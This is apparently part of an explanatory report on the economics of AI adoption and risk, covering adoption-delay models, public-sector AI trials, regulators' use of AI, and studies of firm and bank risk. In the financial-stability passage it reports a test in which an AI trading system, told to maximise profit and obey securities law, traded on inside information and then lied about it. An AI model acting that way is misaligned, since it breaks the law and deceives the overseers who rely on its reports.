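The size of this effect depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4%, growth of 3.8% makes future losses enormous, whereas at 3.2% the same loss would cost $125. The effect reverses when the potential damage is smaller than the output the technology produces, because the technology would then be worth keeping even after a disaster, and faster growth justifies faster adoption. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for using AI to run a power grid than for using it to draft marketing emails.

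Companies would adopt the technology faster than is best for society because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-written disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about the harm the technology might do in each one. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the most dangerous ones wait until the technology has a better record.

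### When harm shows only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans objects that many harms appear only once people use it. Laboratory tests might reveal nothing wrong with a new social media algorithm that later changes how millions of people behave. Regulators would then learn little by waiting, and the case for delay would be weaker.

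Gans's model has two periods. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, has a 25% chance of also causing harm of 4, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. The expected gain from using it in the first period is 1 − 0.25 × 4, or zero. If everyone uses it in the first period, regulators learn whether it is harmful and can withdraw it if it is. That leaves a 75% chance of a gain of 1 in the second period, worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If nobody uses it in the first period, regulators learn nothing, and the expected gain stays at zero.

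If adoption is irreversible, full adoption in the first period has an expected gain of zero, because the 25% chance of getting stuck with a net loss of 3 cancels the 75% chance of a gain of 1. The best choice is then to adopt the technology in half the economy, which gives regulators a 50% chance of discovering any harm and leaves only half the economy stuck if they find it. The expected gain is about 0.17.

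Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that trying a technology in a few sectors may be a good way to learn about it. The two papers disagree more about how regulators learn most than about caution, and both favour a gradual start when adoption is hard to reverse. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that a society can survive and study, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning from use is a poor strategy for one of Bostrom's black balls, because the first clear evidence of danger might be the catastrophe.

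Regulators have to rely on laboratory tests, near misses and theory for dangers of that kind. Gans thinks better laboratory testing is worth pursuing because it could be the cheapest way to learn. Drug regulators and building inspectors already depend on tests done before a product reaches the public. If AI cut a two-year safety test to two months without making it less reliable, a regulator could ask for the test before approval and delay a useful product much less. But some of the most important tests track how people respond over several years, and faster computers shorten those very little.

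## Whether the gains reach governments and regulators

Both optimistic views of AI depend on public bodies gaining from it too. Growing wealth lowers risk only if governments put some of it toward protection, and warning tools help only if officials use them. A regulator, for example, benefits from faster safety tests only if its staff have time to read the results.

Public bodies have often gained little from new technology. Productivity in British public services grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, despite two decades of programmes to digitise them, and in 2023 it was still about 4% lower than before the pandemic. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) cite these official figures in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* In March 2025 they surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries, and found that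 74% had used some form of AI at work.

Many of these workers had started using AI on their own. In the EU countries, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The most common uses were office tasks such as writing emails, and working directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. The respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, so they may be keener on technology than most public servants. Even so, their answers suggest that individuals save some time while their agencies work much as before.

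### What officials say they save

In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 British officials had access for three months to Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The 7,115 who answered a survey reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day.

The officials were not timed but estimated how much time they saved by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The researchers averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Officials who liked the tool may also have been more likely to answer. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes.

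American volunteers gave a much higher figure. Pennsylvania's state government gave ChatGPT to 175 employees from 14 agencies, and in the final survey they estimated that using it for 35 minutes a day saved them 95 minutes. *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the volunteers did not represent the state's whole workforce, and that people who gave up on the tool may have ignored the surveys. Massachusetts announced a larger rollout in February 2026, saying it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 people in its executive branch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

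Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a larger trial, with about 5,765 Copilot licences in 56 agencies. *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reports that participants estimated they saved around an hour a day on summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information. Only a third of them used Copilot daily, and checking and correcting its output used up some of the time saved. About six in ten managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's output, which makes it harder to know which documents need a closer look.

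Only one of the large trials had a sizeable comparison group. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who did not. After adjusting for differences in jobs, backgrounds and keenness on AI, the evaluation estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This is probably the best of the self-reported figures, but the department did not assign licences at random or measure how long tasks took before the trial. It also gave no licences to frontline jobcentre staff.

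### Why saved minutes may not become output

For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), Britain's Department for Business and Trade asked 1,000 officials with Copilot licences to keep a diary of how they used the tool for a week, and about a third did. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it.

The evaluators then made two corrections. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the official didn't use Copilot's output, or if the official did the task only because Copilot was available. For example, if someone spends half an hour making pictures that a presentation didn't need, that half hour is a loss, even if drawing them by hand would have taken two hours.

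| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The second correction can understate the benefits of AI because it counts time spent on extra tasks as a loss. For example, a food inspector might use Copilot to read an old complaint file that nobody would otherwise have opened. This takes extra time, but the inspector may find a dangerous kitchen. If AI improves public safety by letting officials check more, some of the benefit will come from tasks like this.

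People also misjudge how long tasks take. The evaluators watched six Copilot users and five non-users complete set tasks. The users summarised reports more accurately and in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for non-users. But they took 25 minutes over a spreadsheet analysis that non-users finished in 21, and made more mistakes, even though the diaries had shown a time saving on data analysis. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that when people report saving time on a task, it may actually have taken them longer.

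Agencies can also save time without increasing their output. Some officials at the Department for Business and Trade spent the saved time on training or a lunchtime walk, and 40% of Australian respondents moved time to work such as mentoring and strategic planning. These uses may be worthwhile, but they don't mean that the agency handles more cases. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 79% of users said AI had made them more productive, but only 29% said that others now expected more of them. Where expectations stay the same, the saved time may become slack, but twenty spare minutes scattered through each day are much less useful in an emergency than a spare team.

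The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity. However, productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so the evaluation could have missed an effect.

A Brazilian internal control office measured its average time to process a case, which fell by 18%, from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024, when it was using AI. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) treats this as a 22% increase in capacity. But a case can spend most of its 15 days waiting in a queue, so the average can fall without anyone doing more work per hour. There was also no similar office without AI for comparison. The figure is still more useful than a survey of staff, because a shorter wait matters to the people whose cases the office handles.

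### Two randomised trials

The Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises banks and insurers, ran a small randomised trial with 143 of its staff (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*). Some had access to tools built on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, and the rest worked without AI.

One task was to answer questions about an insurer's report on its finances. Staff with AI said they took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for the others, and graders who didn't know who had used AI scored their answers 17% higher. Staff who had done worst on an earlier test gained the most. On the other task, analysing a large insurance dataset, staff with AI were no faster and scored 12% lower.

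The AI helped most when an answer lay in one section of the report, and did worse when staff had to combine information from different parts. That is a serious weakness in a supervisor's tool, because an insurer's problems may show up only when someone compares its investments on one page with its promises to customers on another. Newer models are much better at both kinds of work, so the loss on the data task may have shrunk or disappeared. The trial can't show whether faster reading would lead the central bank to examine more insurers.

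A Swiss trial tested whether AI could improve officials' decisions about where to place refugees. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) covers 2,000 refugee cases that officials placed between 2020 and 2023. A placement tool randomly assigned about half of them to AI-based matching, and the researchers followed all of them for three years. The matching improved employment through better placements, not by saving officials' time. Regulators' decisions are harder to test this way because the disasters they prevent are hard to count.

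### How slow steps limit the gain

Even if AI makes an official's task much faster, the whole process may speed up only a little. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI makes a share p of a process s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1−p) + p/s).

Suppose a chemical plant's licence takes 100 days to process. Officials spend 50 of them reading the application, comparing it with the rules and drafting a decision. The other 50 go on public consultation, legal review and waiting for a senior official's signature. If AI makes the reading, comparing and drafting ten times faster, those steps take 5 days and the whole process takes 55, which is only about 1.8 times faster.

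| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Once the licence takes 55 days, even a perfect AI could cut only 5 more days, and getting the signature a week sooner would save more time. Procurement causes a further delay because an agency must buy a tool before it can use it.

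Some of the slow steps protect people. During a consultation, a neighbour may point out that the site floods, which the applicant never mentioned. Legal review makes it less likely that a court will overturn a safety condition. Leaving a form on a desk for three weeks adds no protection, so an agency that wants to go faster without adding risk should reduce these delays before it cuts consultation.

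The slow steps are also often where AI assistants have helped least. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less suitable because their work depends on context and exact wording. In Pennsylvania, a participant who asked ChatGPT for relevant court cases found it had invented some. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but a lawyer answerable for the advice may still want to read every word.

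Speeding up one step can also overload the next. If officials go from drafting 10 licences a month to drafting 20, but lawyers can review only 12, the backlog grows by 8 a month. Managers could hire more lawyers, slow the drafting or ask the lawyers to read less carefully. The last choice would raise output but reduce safety.

### Regulators and the firms they supervise

Financial regulators are behind financial firms in adopting AI, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Of the 352 financial firms surveyed, 40% had moved beyond pilots to advanced use of AI, compared with 20% of the 130 central banks and other regulators. Almost half the regulators were still exploring AI or barely using it.

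The gap is narrower for older institutions. Among banks and other traditional firms, 30% had reached advanced use, compared with 47% of newer financial technology companies. About a third of regulators in rich countries had reached that stage, but only a tenth of those in poorer countries had. A regulator in a rich country may therefore be roughly level with a typical established bank, while one in a poorer country is probably well behind.

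Regulators also know little about how firms use AI. Only 24% collected data on AI adoption by the firms they supervise, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. 5% tracked whether AI was making markets move together, which could matter if many banks' systems sold at the same moment.

### Whether regulators check more or approve faster

Financial regulators have so far used AI more for checking than for approving. The table shows how many of those surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance were using or piloting AI for each kind of work.

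| Work | Share of regulators using or piloting AI |
|---|---|
| Watching markets for misconduct | 31% |
| Supervising firms' defences against money laundering | 27% |
| Monitoring risks to the whole financial system | 20% |
| Testing how the financial system would cope with a crisis | 13% |
| Approving products or services | 9% |

These projects offer some support for the view that AI will strengthen oversight, though most were only pilots. Regulators may be avoiding AI in approvals because a company that is refused a licence can demand an explanation, which some AI systems can't provide. If later systems provide better explanations, the balance could shift towards faster approval. Regulators also use AI less for system-wide dangers than for misconduct, even though a banking crisis does far more harm than a single case of fraud.

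Other regulators face more pressure to be quick. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI tool called Elsa. It said it was using Elsa to review clinical trial plans faster, shorten scientific evaluations and pick the most important targets for inspection. Faster reviews could bring drugs to patients sooner, and better-chosen inspections could catch more faults in factories. The announcement can't show whether patients will be safer, because that depends on whether reviewers still find as many problems when they work faster.

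In nuclear power, some of the early gains may go to applicants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Two months later Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a project to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports for such applications. If its reviewers don't become faster too, the commission will have to check less or hire more people to meet the deadline.

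Speed and safety conflict less for hurricane forecasters, who already use AI, because an earlier warning gives a city more time to prepare without removing any check.

### When citizens use AI too

AI also makes it easier for people to send things to the government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for surges in demand on public services caused by citizens' use of AI. For example, someone who would once have given up on a long complaint form can now have an AI system fill it in.

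Even a modest surge in cases could use up the gains measured so far. If an office's staff each save 26 minutes a day and spend all of it on cases, the office can handle about 6% more. But if AI-written submissions raise the number of cases by 10%, about 4% of each month's cases will still go unhandled.

Some of the extra work is valuable. A factory worker who finds official language difficult may use AI to report a faulty safety valve, which an inspectorate should want to know about. But inspectors could overlook the report among hundreds of weak complaints. AI that sorts reports by urgency could then do more for safety than AI that helps staff write replies.

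### The case for faster but careful adoption

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government is falling behind private companies in using AI and needs to catch up carefully. The Department of Defense accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies are especially slow. Vaintrob blames a shortage of technical staff, complicated procurement, old computer systems and burdensome legal requirements. Officials also have little reason to try something new, since they risk blame if it fails and gain little if it works.

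Vaintrob expects the gap to matter more as AI improves. A government that can't keep up may be unable to check what AI companies say about their systems, or respond to several AI-related problems at once. Companies with better tools could also gain political influence over agencies that depend on their expertise. If the government had AI of its own, its standards institute could test new models quickly, and its cybersecurity agency could continuously search public systems for weaknesses.

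Vaintrob also argues that slow adoption now makes rushed adoption later more likely. If an agency that has avoided AI for years suffers an embarrassing cyberattack, its leaders may demand an AI system within weeks, before anyone can test it or train the staff. By then the systems may be more capable and more dangerous to misuse, and there may be fewer companies to buy from. An agency that had started with small projects would have people who knew what could go wrong. This is plausible, but she offers no data comparing gradual and rushed adoption.

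Vaintrob warns that adoption carries risks. Someone who controls a government's AI systems could use them to steer its decisions, automated military systems could escalate a conflict, and rival countries could respond by rushing their own systems into use. She recommends hiring more technical staff, testing AI before agencies use it for high-stakes work, and letting several agencies rely on one approval of the same product. She also wants teams of outside experts ready to help if a crisis forces the government to adopt AI quickly.

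The survey by Esnaashari and colleagues supports part of this argument. Many officials use AI with or without their employer's approval, often with little guidance. Only 8% of the British respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI, which had been public for more than a year. An agency that refuses to adopt AI officially may therefore be left with unofficial use that nobody has tested.

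A serious objection is that governments lack the will to regulate dangerous technology more than they lack the competence. Better software for civil servants won't persuade a minister who doesn't want to restrict AI companies. It could even make restrictions less likely, because an agency whose staff rely on a company's AI every day may hesitate to support a rule that would make the product worse or force the company to withdraw it. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models.

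The same survey contains evidence for both sides. It found that 43% of regulators have no plans to collect information on how banks use AI, although they could do so by sending banks a questionnaire, without using AI themselves. That looks more like a lack of will or attention than a lack of technology. But nearly half the regulators said that a shortage of skilled people held back their use of AI, and 79% named investment in supervisory tools and skills as a priority.

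The will to act can also change faster than competence. A disaster can make politicians demand action overnight, but an agency may need years to hire experts, replace its computers and learn which AI systems it can trust. This is a good reason to build competence before the will to use it exists, through in-house experts, tools that help officials find dangers, and contracts with more than one supplier, so that an agency can restrict a company without losing software it needs.

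## Whether firms and banks that adopt AI take less risk

Regulators would have less to do if AI made the firms they supervise more careful. Research on how managers behave gives reasons to expect more caution at first, but also to doubt that it would last.

### Slack and profit targets

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that slack, such as spare cash and staff, affects a firm in two ways. It cushions shocks, so a company can lose a big customer without doing anything desperate. It also funds experiments that managers would reject if money were short. A firm could therefore use the slack from an AI productivity gain to get through a recession or to launch a risky product.

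Cyert and March also thought that managers judge profits against a target, based on the firm's past results and those of similar firms, and look for something new to try when they miss it. Edward Bowman's *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management* (1980) reported that in most of the industries Bowman studied, companies with higher average profits also had steadier profits, although finance theory suggests that higher returns should come with more risk. One explanation, which fits Cyert and March's idea, is that companies in trouble gamble more. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), March and Zur Shapira drew on interviews with executives, who thought risks were more justified when a firm was missing its targets. A threat to the firm's survival could make them cautious again.

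On this theory, a productivity gain should reduce a firm's risk-taking until its target catches up with the higher return. Suppose a company aims for an 8% return and earns it. AI raises the return to 10%, and each year the managers move the target halfway towards the latest result. The company beats its target by 2 points in the first year, 1 point in the second and half a point in the third. In the fourth year the target is 9.75%. If rivals have adopted the same tool by then and competition pushes the return back to 8%, the company misses its target by 1.75 points. Its managers then have a reason to take more risk, even though the company earns as much as it did before AI.

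### Steadier sales and more market risk

*Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025) found that American firms that invested more in AI became steadier, with sales, earnings and cash flow that fluctuated less than those of firms that invested less.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* (2023), the same economists, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, found a less reassuring pattern in the share prices of 846 listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. They identified the skills that job adverts tend to list alongside terms such as "machine learning", then searched CVs for those skills to estimate the share of each company's staff who worked on AI. Such staff were so rare that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment meant adding about one AI worker for every 385 employees.

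The economists measured systematic risk with a number called beta:

β = covariance of the share's return with the market's return / variance of the market's return.

A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a rise in beta of about 0.05. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall 12% when the market falls 10%; with this increase, it would tend to fall 12.5%. The total volatility of the shares did not change, because the firm-specific part seems to have shrunk, though the evidence for that is weaker.

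This shift makes no difference to someone who owns a single share, but it does to someone who owns many. The variance of a share's return has two parts:

total variance = β² × market variance + firm-specific variance.

Suppose the market's volatility is 16% a year, and a fund divides its money equally among the shares of 100 companies, each with a beta of 1.2 and a volatility of 30%. Most of the firm-specific ups and downs cancel out, so the fund's volatility is 19.3%. If every beta rises to 1.25 while each share's volatility stays at 30%, the fund's volatility rises to 20.1%, because more of the companies do badly at the same time. The same risk applies to pension funds and banks, which also rely on some of their investments doing well when others fail.

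Betas across the market, weighted by company size, always average 1, so higher betas at some firms must come with lower ones at others. The finding therefore doesn't show that the whole stock market became riskier.

Babina and colleagues think that betas rose because AI gives firms the option to launch new products, which is worth most when the economy is booming. Their data fit this explanation. Beta rose by 0.08 on days when the market did better than average and by 0.04 on other days. It also rose about twice as much on days with a lot of AI news as on days with little. Investments in robotics and other information technology had no clear effect on beta. If the explanation is right, these firms resemble the companies Cyert and March described, which spend slack on experiments, and most of the extra market risk is a chance of doing unusually well in good times.

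The study can't establish that AI caused the change. The estimated effect fell by half, from 0.11, once the economists accounted for differences such as company size, research spending and local wages. Differences they could not measure may explain some of the remaining effect. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that companies with high betas were more likely to invest in AI later.

According to *Artificial intelligence and firm resilience*, firms that had adopted AI before COVID-19 had higher share returns and lower share volatility when markets fell at the peak of the crisis. But lockdowns favoured companies that could work and sell online, so AI adopters might not have the same advantage in a banking crisis or a war.

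### Why French firms became less steady

By contrast, *Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics* (Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues, 2025) found that productivity growth between 2014 and 2019 was 6–10% more volatile at French firms that used AI to make predictions in 2018 than at firms that didn't. The data came from a survey of about 9,000 firms with at least ten employees. The survey didn't ask when each firm had started using AI, so some of the volatility may come from years before it had any. However, the researchers found no such difference between the same groups of firms in an earlier period, before this kind of AI was available.

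The extra volatility appeared only at firms that bought all their AI from outside suppliers, and it was smaller at those where engineers and technicians did more of the work. This may explain the contrast with the United States. Babina and colleagues measured AI investment by counting employees with AI skills, so the firms that scored highest in their study were those best able to build or adapt AI. Buying a forecasting tool may make a firm more volatile if nobody there can tell when the forecasts are wrong.

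### Default and crash risk in China

Several studies use Chinese companies, whose annual reports contain a lot of data on AI. Ren, Feng and Xiao, in *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, studied listed firms from 2006 to 2023 and measured AI investment in four ways, using AI-related assets, keywords in annual reports, a language model's reading of those reports, and job adverts. They measured risk by distance to default, roughly the number of standard deviations a firm's value would have to fall before the firm could not cover its debts.

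Firms that invested more in AI were slightly closer to default a year later on all four measures. For an average firm, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment raised the chance of default from 1.43% to between 1.48% and 1.55%.

Ren and colleagues then split each firm's AI investment into a normal part, which follows the market average, and a firm-specific part, which they call excessive when the firm invests above that average. Normal investment was associated with less default risk and excessive investment with more. The evidence on normal investment is weak because the market average is the same for every firm in a given year. The study therefore only shows that default risk was lower in years when Chinese firms as a whole invested more in AI. A stronger economy in those years could produce the same pattern, and the researchers could not control for it.

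The result for excessive investment is more reliable because it comes from comparing firms within the same year. But the effect is tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in excessive investment shortens the distance to default by 0.3–0.6%. The researchers also didn't identify a level above which investment becomes harmful.

Managers who already like risk may buy more AI, in which case the AI did not make them bolder. Ren and colleagues found that firms tended to invest more than the benchmark if they had overconfident chief executives, a history of volatile profits or many competitors, although this did not hold for every measure of AI.

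*Artificial Intelligence as a Risk Control Mechanism* reports a more favourable result for Chinese companies outside finance between 2016 and 2024. Those that invested more in AI had a lower risk of a sudden collapse in their share price. Such collapses can happen when managers hide bad news for months and it all comes out at once. AI may make problems harder to hide by improving a firm's internal information. The link was stronger where executives owned more of the company and weaker where the chief executive had more power, perhaps because a powerful one can ignore a warning or keep it from shareholders.

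A firm could hide less bad news and still take bigger risks. Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, cite one study in which AI reduced firms' financial risk, and another in which firms that used AI deeply were about 6.5% more inclined to take risks in their investments and borrowing. In their own data on Chinese firms, counts of AI keywords and patents helped predict which firms would get into financial trouble. But whether more AI predicted more or less trouble depended on which years they used to train their models, so the relationship is a poor basis for a general rule.

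### Less stable banks in China

Risk-taking by banks matters more to the public than risk-taking by most firms, because other people bear part of a bank's losses. Ongena, Drăgan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Disclosure and Bank Stability*, studied the annual reports of major listed Chinese banks from 2013 to 2024. When a bank's disclosures about AI increased by one standard deviation, its Z-score was about 20% lower the following year.

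The Z-score measures how far a bank is from insolvency:

Z = (return on assets + equity/assets) / standard deviation of return on assets.

A bank's Z-score is its cushion against losses (its return on assets plus its ratio of equity to assets) divided by the standard deviation of that return. Suppose a bank earns 1% on its assets and has equity worth 8% of them. If the standard deviation of its return is 0.1%, its Z-score is 9/0.1, or 90, so the return would have to fall by 90 standard deviations to wipe out the equity. If the standard deviation rises to 0.125%, the score falls by 20%, to 72, even though the cushion is the same.

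Something similar seems to have happened in China. The lower scores came mainly from more volatile earnings, together with lower profits. The evidence that the banks' capital changed was weaker. The link was strongest at banks with poor-quality loans, and weaker at those that had set aside more money for bad loans or earned more on their lending.

Even after the drop, a typical score would still be very far from insolvency. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used 227 yearly observations from 35 banks, and a typical score was about 143. A fall of a fifth would lower that to about 114. The scores are high because the banks reported very smooth profits, and the formula doesn't measure how they would cope with a crisis unlike anything in the previous few years.

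Another difficulty is that the study measures AI use by counting keywords. A bank that mentions AI twice as often may use it more, or may only write about it more. In the earlier version, words about cloud computing and big data made up two-thirds of the AI index. The latest version partly addresses this problem, because the link remains after Ongena and colleagues account for related technologies, and general talk about digital technology shows no similar link. In the earlier version, they also found lower scores at banks that reported larger investments in AI, which are harder to inflate than a word count.

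The timing in the earlier version is a bigger problem. It compared a bank's Z-score for 2020, for example, with the keywords in its 2019 report. But that score measured volatility using the bank's profits between 2016 and 2019, so most of the swings happened before the bank published the report. The study therefore can't show that AI came first. A bank with unsteady profits may have turned to AI as a remedy, or promoted it to reassure investors.

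Volatile earnings also don't prove that a bank chose to take more risk, since installing a large computer system can disrupt profits too. Evidence on lending is more direct. Drăgan and colleagues cite a study by Rauf (2026), which found that American banks that adopted AI gave more mortgages to riskier borrowers and charged them higher interest, but did not have more bad loans. These banks seem to have used better predictions to lend to people they would once have refused, which helps the borrowers and may be sound. It is unclear whether the predictions would stay accurate in a recession, when many borrowers lose their jobs at once.

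### What computers did for banks in 2008

*The Importance of Technology in Banking during a Crisis* (Pierri and Timmer, 2022) examines an earlier technology, the personal computer, in the 2008 financial crisis. It compares bad loans at American banks that had different numbers of computers per employee before the crisis. A bank one standard deviation above average in computers per employee had about 10% fewer bad loans, relative to its assets, between 2007 and 2010. It also cut its lending less.

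Pierri and Timmer tested other explanations for why banks with more computers had fewer bad loans. These banks had not specialised in safer kinds of lending. They also hadn't just sold off their worst mortgages, because the mortgages they sold did better than those sold by other banks. This suggests that they were better at choosing borrowers. To check whether better management explained the result, Pierri and Timmer used the distance from each bank's headquarters to the nearest land-grant college, a type of college founded to teach technical subjects. Banks closer to one tended to have more computers, and this comparison also linked computers to fewer bad loans.

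This is the strongest evidence that information technology can make banks safer, although an office computer in 2005 did much less than AI does now. Before the crisis, banks with many computers had about the same share of bad loans as banks with few, so a study that ended in 2006 would have found no benefit. Research on AI-assisted lending may miss benefits or dangers in the same way, because most of the data on AI and banks come from years without a comparable banking crisis.

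### Evidence from generative AI

Much of the data in this research also predates the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The data in Babina and colleagues' share-price study end in 2018, and the French data end in 2019. The Chinese studies run to 2023 or 2024, but most of their data are older.

One exception is *The Innovation Tax*, in which Kikuchi (2026) studied 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025. Kikuchi estimates that adopting generative AI lowered a bank's return on equity by 4.3 percentage points (5.2 at smaller banks and 1.3 at large ones), and attributes this to the cost of implementing the technology. Lower profits would leave banks with less money to absorb losses, and on March and Shapira's account, managers who missed their targets would be more willing to take risks.

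An effect of this size is hard to believe. Many banks earn a return on equity of around 10%, so the estimate implies that generative AI cost adopters a large part of their profits. Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if it mentioned generative AI in its filings, and used the release of ChatGPT as the starting point. US interest rates were rising sharply then, and several regional banks failed a few months later. If those events hurt adopters more than other banks, they would explain the difference that the estimate attributes to AI.

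The French study may be a better guide to the effects of generative AI, because most firms buy generative AI from a few large suppliers. In France, the firms that bought their AI were the ones whose productivity became more volatile. A bank with few technical staff may therefore have more trouble with generative AI than one that can test and adapt it.

### How a risk limit can lead to larger positions

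Banks limit the risks their traders take, often with a measure called value at risk. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. If returns are normally distributed with a daily standard deviation of σ, the largest position a trader can hold is

position = limit/(2.33 × σ).

With a limit of $10 million and a σ of 2%, the trader can hold about $215 million. Suppose a new AI system forecasts prices better and cuts the measured σ to 1%. The trader can now hold about $430 million within the limit. If the trader holds that much, the bank's value at risk is still $10 million, because the larger position offsets the whole improvement. The investor in the earlier portfolio example also responded to better prediction by taking a bigger position, but here the rule allows it automatically, so no manager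 has to decide that more risk is worthwhile.

The bank is now more exposed to events that the system didn't predict. If prices suddenly fall by 10%, it loses $43 million instead of about $21 million. If the system is wrong and σ is still 2%, it loses more than $10 million on about one day in eight.

The limit can also make a crisis worse. When markets become turbulent and the measured σ returns to 2%, the trader has to sell half the position to get back under the limit. If many banks do this on the same day, their sales push prices down further, which raises measured risk again and forces more sales.

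International banking standards now rely more on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. This measure reflects how bad those days are, but it also falls when measured volatility falls, so a limit based on it lets positions grow in the same way. A bank could prevent this by also setting a fixed cap on position size.

No one knows how often AI has had this effect. The studies of Chinese and American banks looked at profits and loans, not at whether traders took larger positions after their forecasts improved. The effect is smaller if traders weren't already using their whole limit.

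AI systems that trade by themselves could also break the rules. *AI and financial stability* (Daníelsson, 2025) describes a test in which researchers told an AI system to maximise profits and obey securities law. The system traded on inside information and then lied about it. A limit on the size of its positions would not have stopped this.

### When many banks use the same model

A model that makes each bank safer can still make the banking system more fragile if all the banks use it. Suppose ten banks each have their own model for judging loans, and each model has a 2% chance per year of missing a serious danger. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more banks miss one in the same year is less than one in a million. Now suppose all ten switch to a shared model with a 1% chance of a miss. The average number of banks that miss a danger falls from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, but about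 once a century all ten miss it together.

Ten bank failures at once do far more than ten times the harm of one. When a single bank fails, healthy banks can take over its deposits and keep lending to its customers. If all the banks have made the same bad loans, none can help, and the government has to rescue them or let credit dry up.

When banks use AI models, their errors are partly shared and partly independent. Banks that use the same supplier still have different customers and data, and their staff can overrule a model. Even before AI, banks copied each other's methods and relied on the same credit ratings, so their errors were never fully independent.

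Kikuchi argues that American banks are already becoming "algorithmically coupled", because a bank's profits tended to be higher when similar banks had adopted generative AI. This is weak evidence for shared failures, because Kikuchi did not observe whether the banks' AI systems made the same decisions. Banks may instead learn from each other's projects, or banks of a similar size may have good years together. Babina and colleagues also found little sign that shared models explained the higher betas in their study. The stock returns of firms that invested in AI came to move more closely with those of firms that had not, which shared AI models could not easily cause.

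The type of AI also matters. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated financial decisions by large language models and by Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely with each other but were prone to something like a bank run, in which each investor withdraws money for fear that the others will. The large language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict. A regulator might prefer that unpredictability to a run, though it would make stress tests less informative. The results come from simulations, whereas real investors also have access to news, deposit insurance and a central bank that can lend in an emergency.

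A supervisor who inspects banks one at a time could find that each bank's model is accurate without noticing that they all use the same one. Few regulators in the Cambridge survey tracked this kind of danger. Drăgan and colleagues recommend that supervisors make banks list the important decisions for which they use AI, such as approving and pricing loans. If the list also named the supplier of each model, supervisors could see how many banks the same fault would affect.

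## Whether AI makes scientific institutions better at finding and handling risks

Scientists often notice a danger before anyone else, and they develop many of the remedies. Journals and research funders influence how well scientists do both by deciding which findings get attention and which uncertain ideas get money.

Some research is risky only because it may fail. If a funder spends $1 million on a long-shot drug against every strain of flu and it doesn't work, the public loses $1 million. But an experiment that makes flu spread more easily could succeed and still start a pandemic if the virus escaped. Science may need more long shots like the flu drug, since one success can make up for many failures, but it needs fewer experiments that endanger the public.

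### More papers on narrower topics

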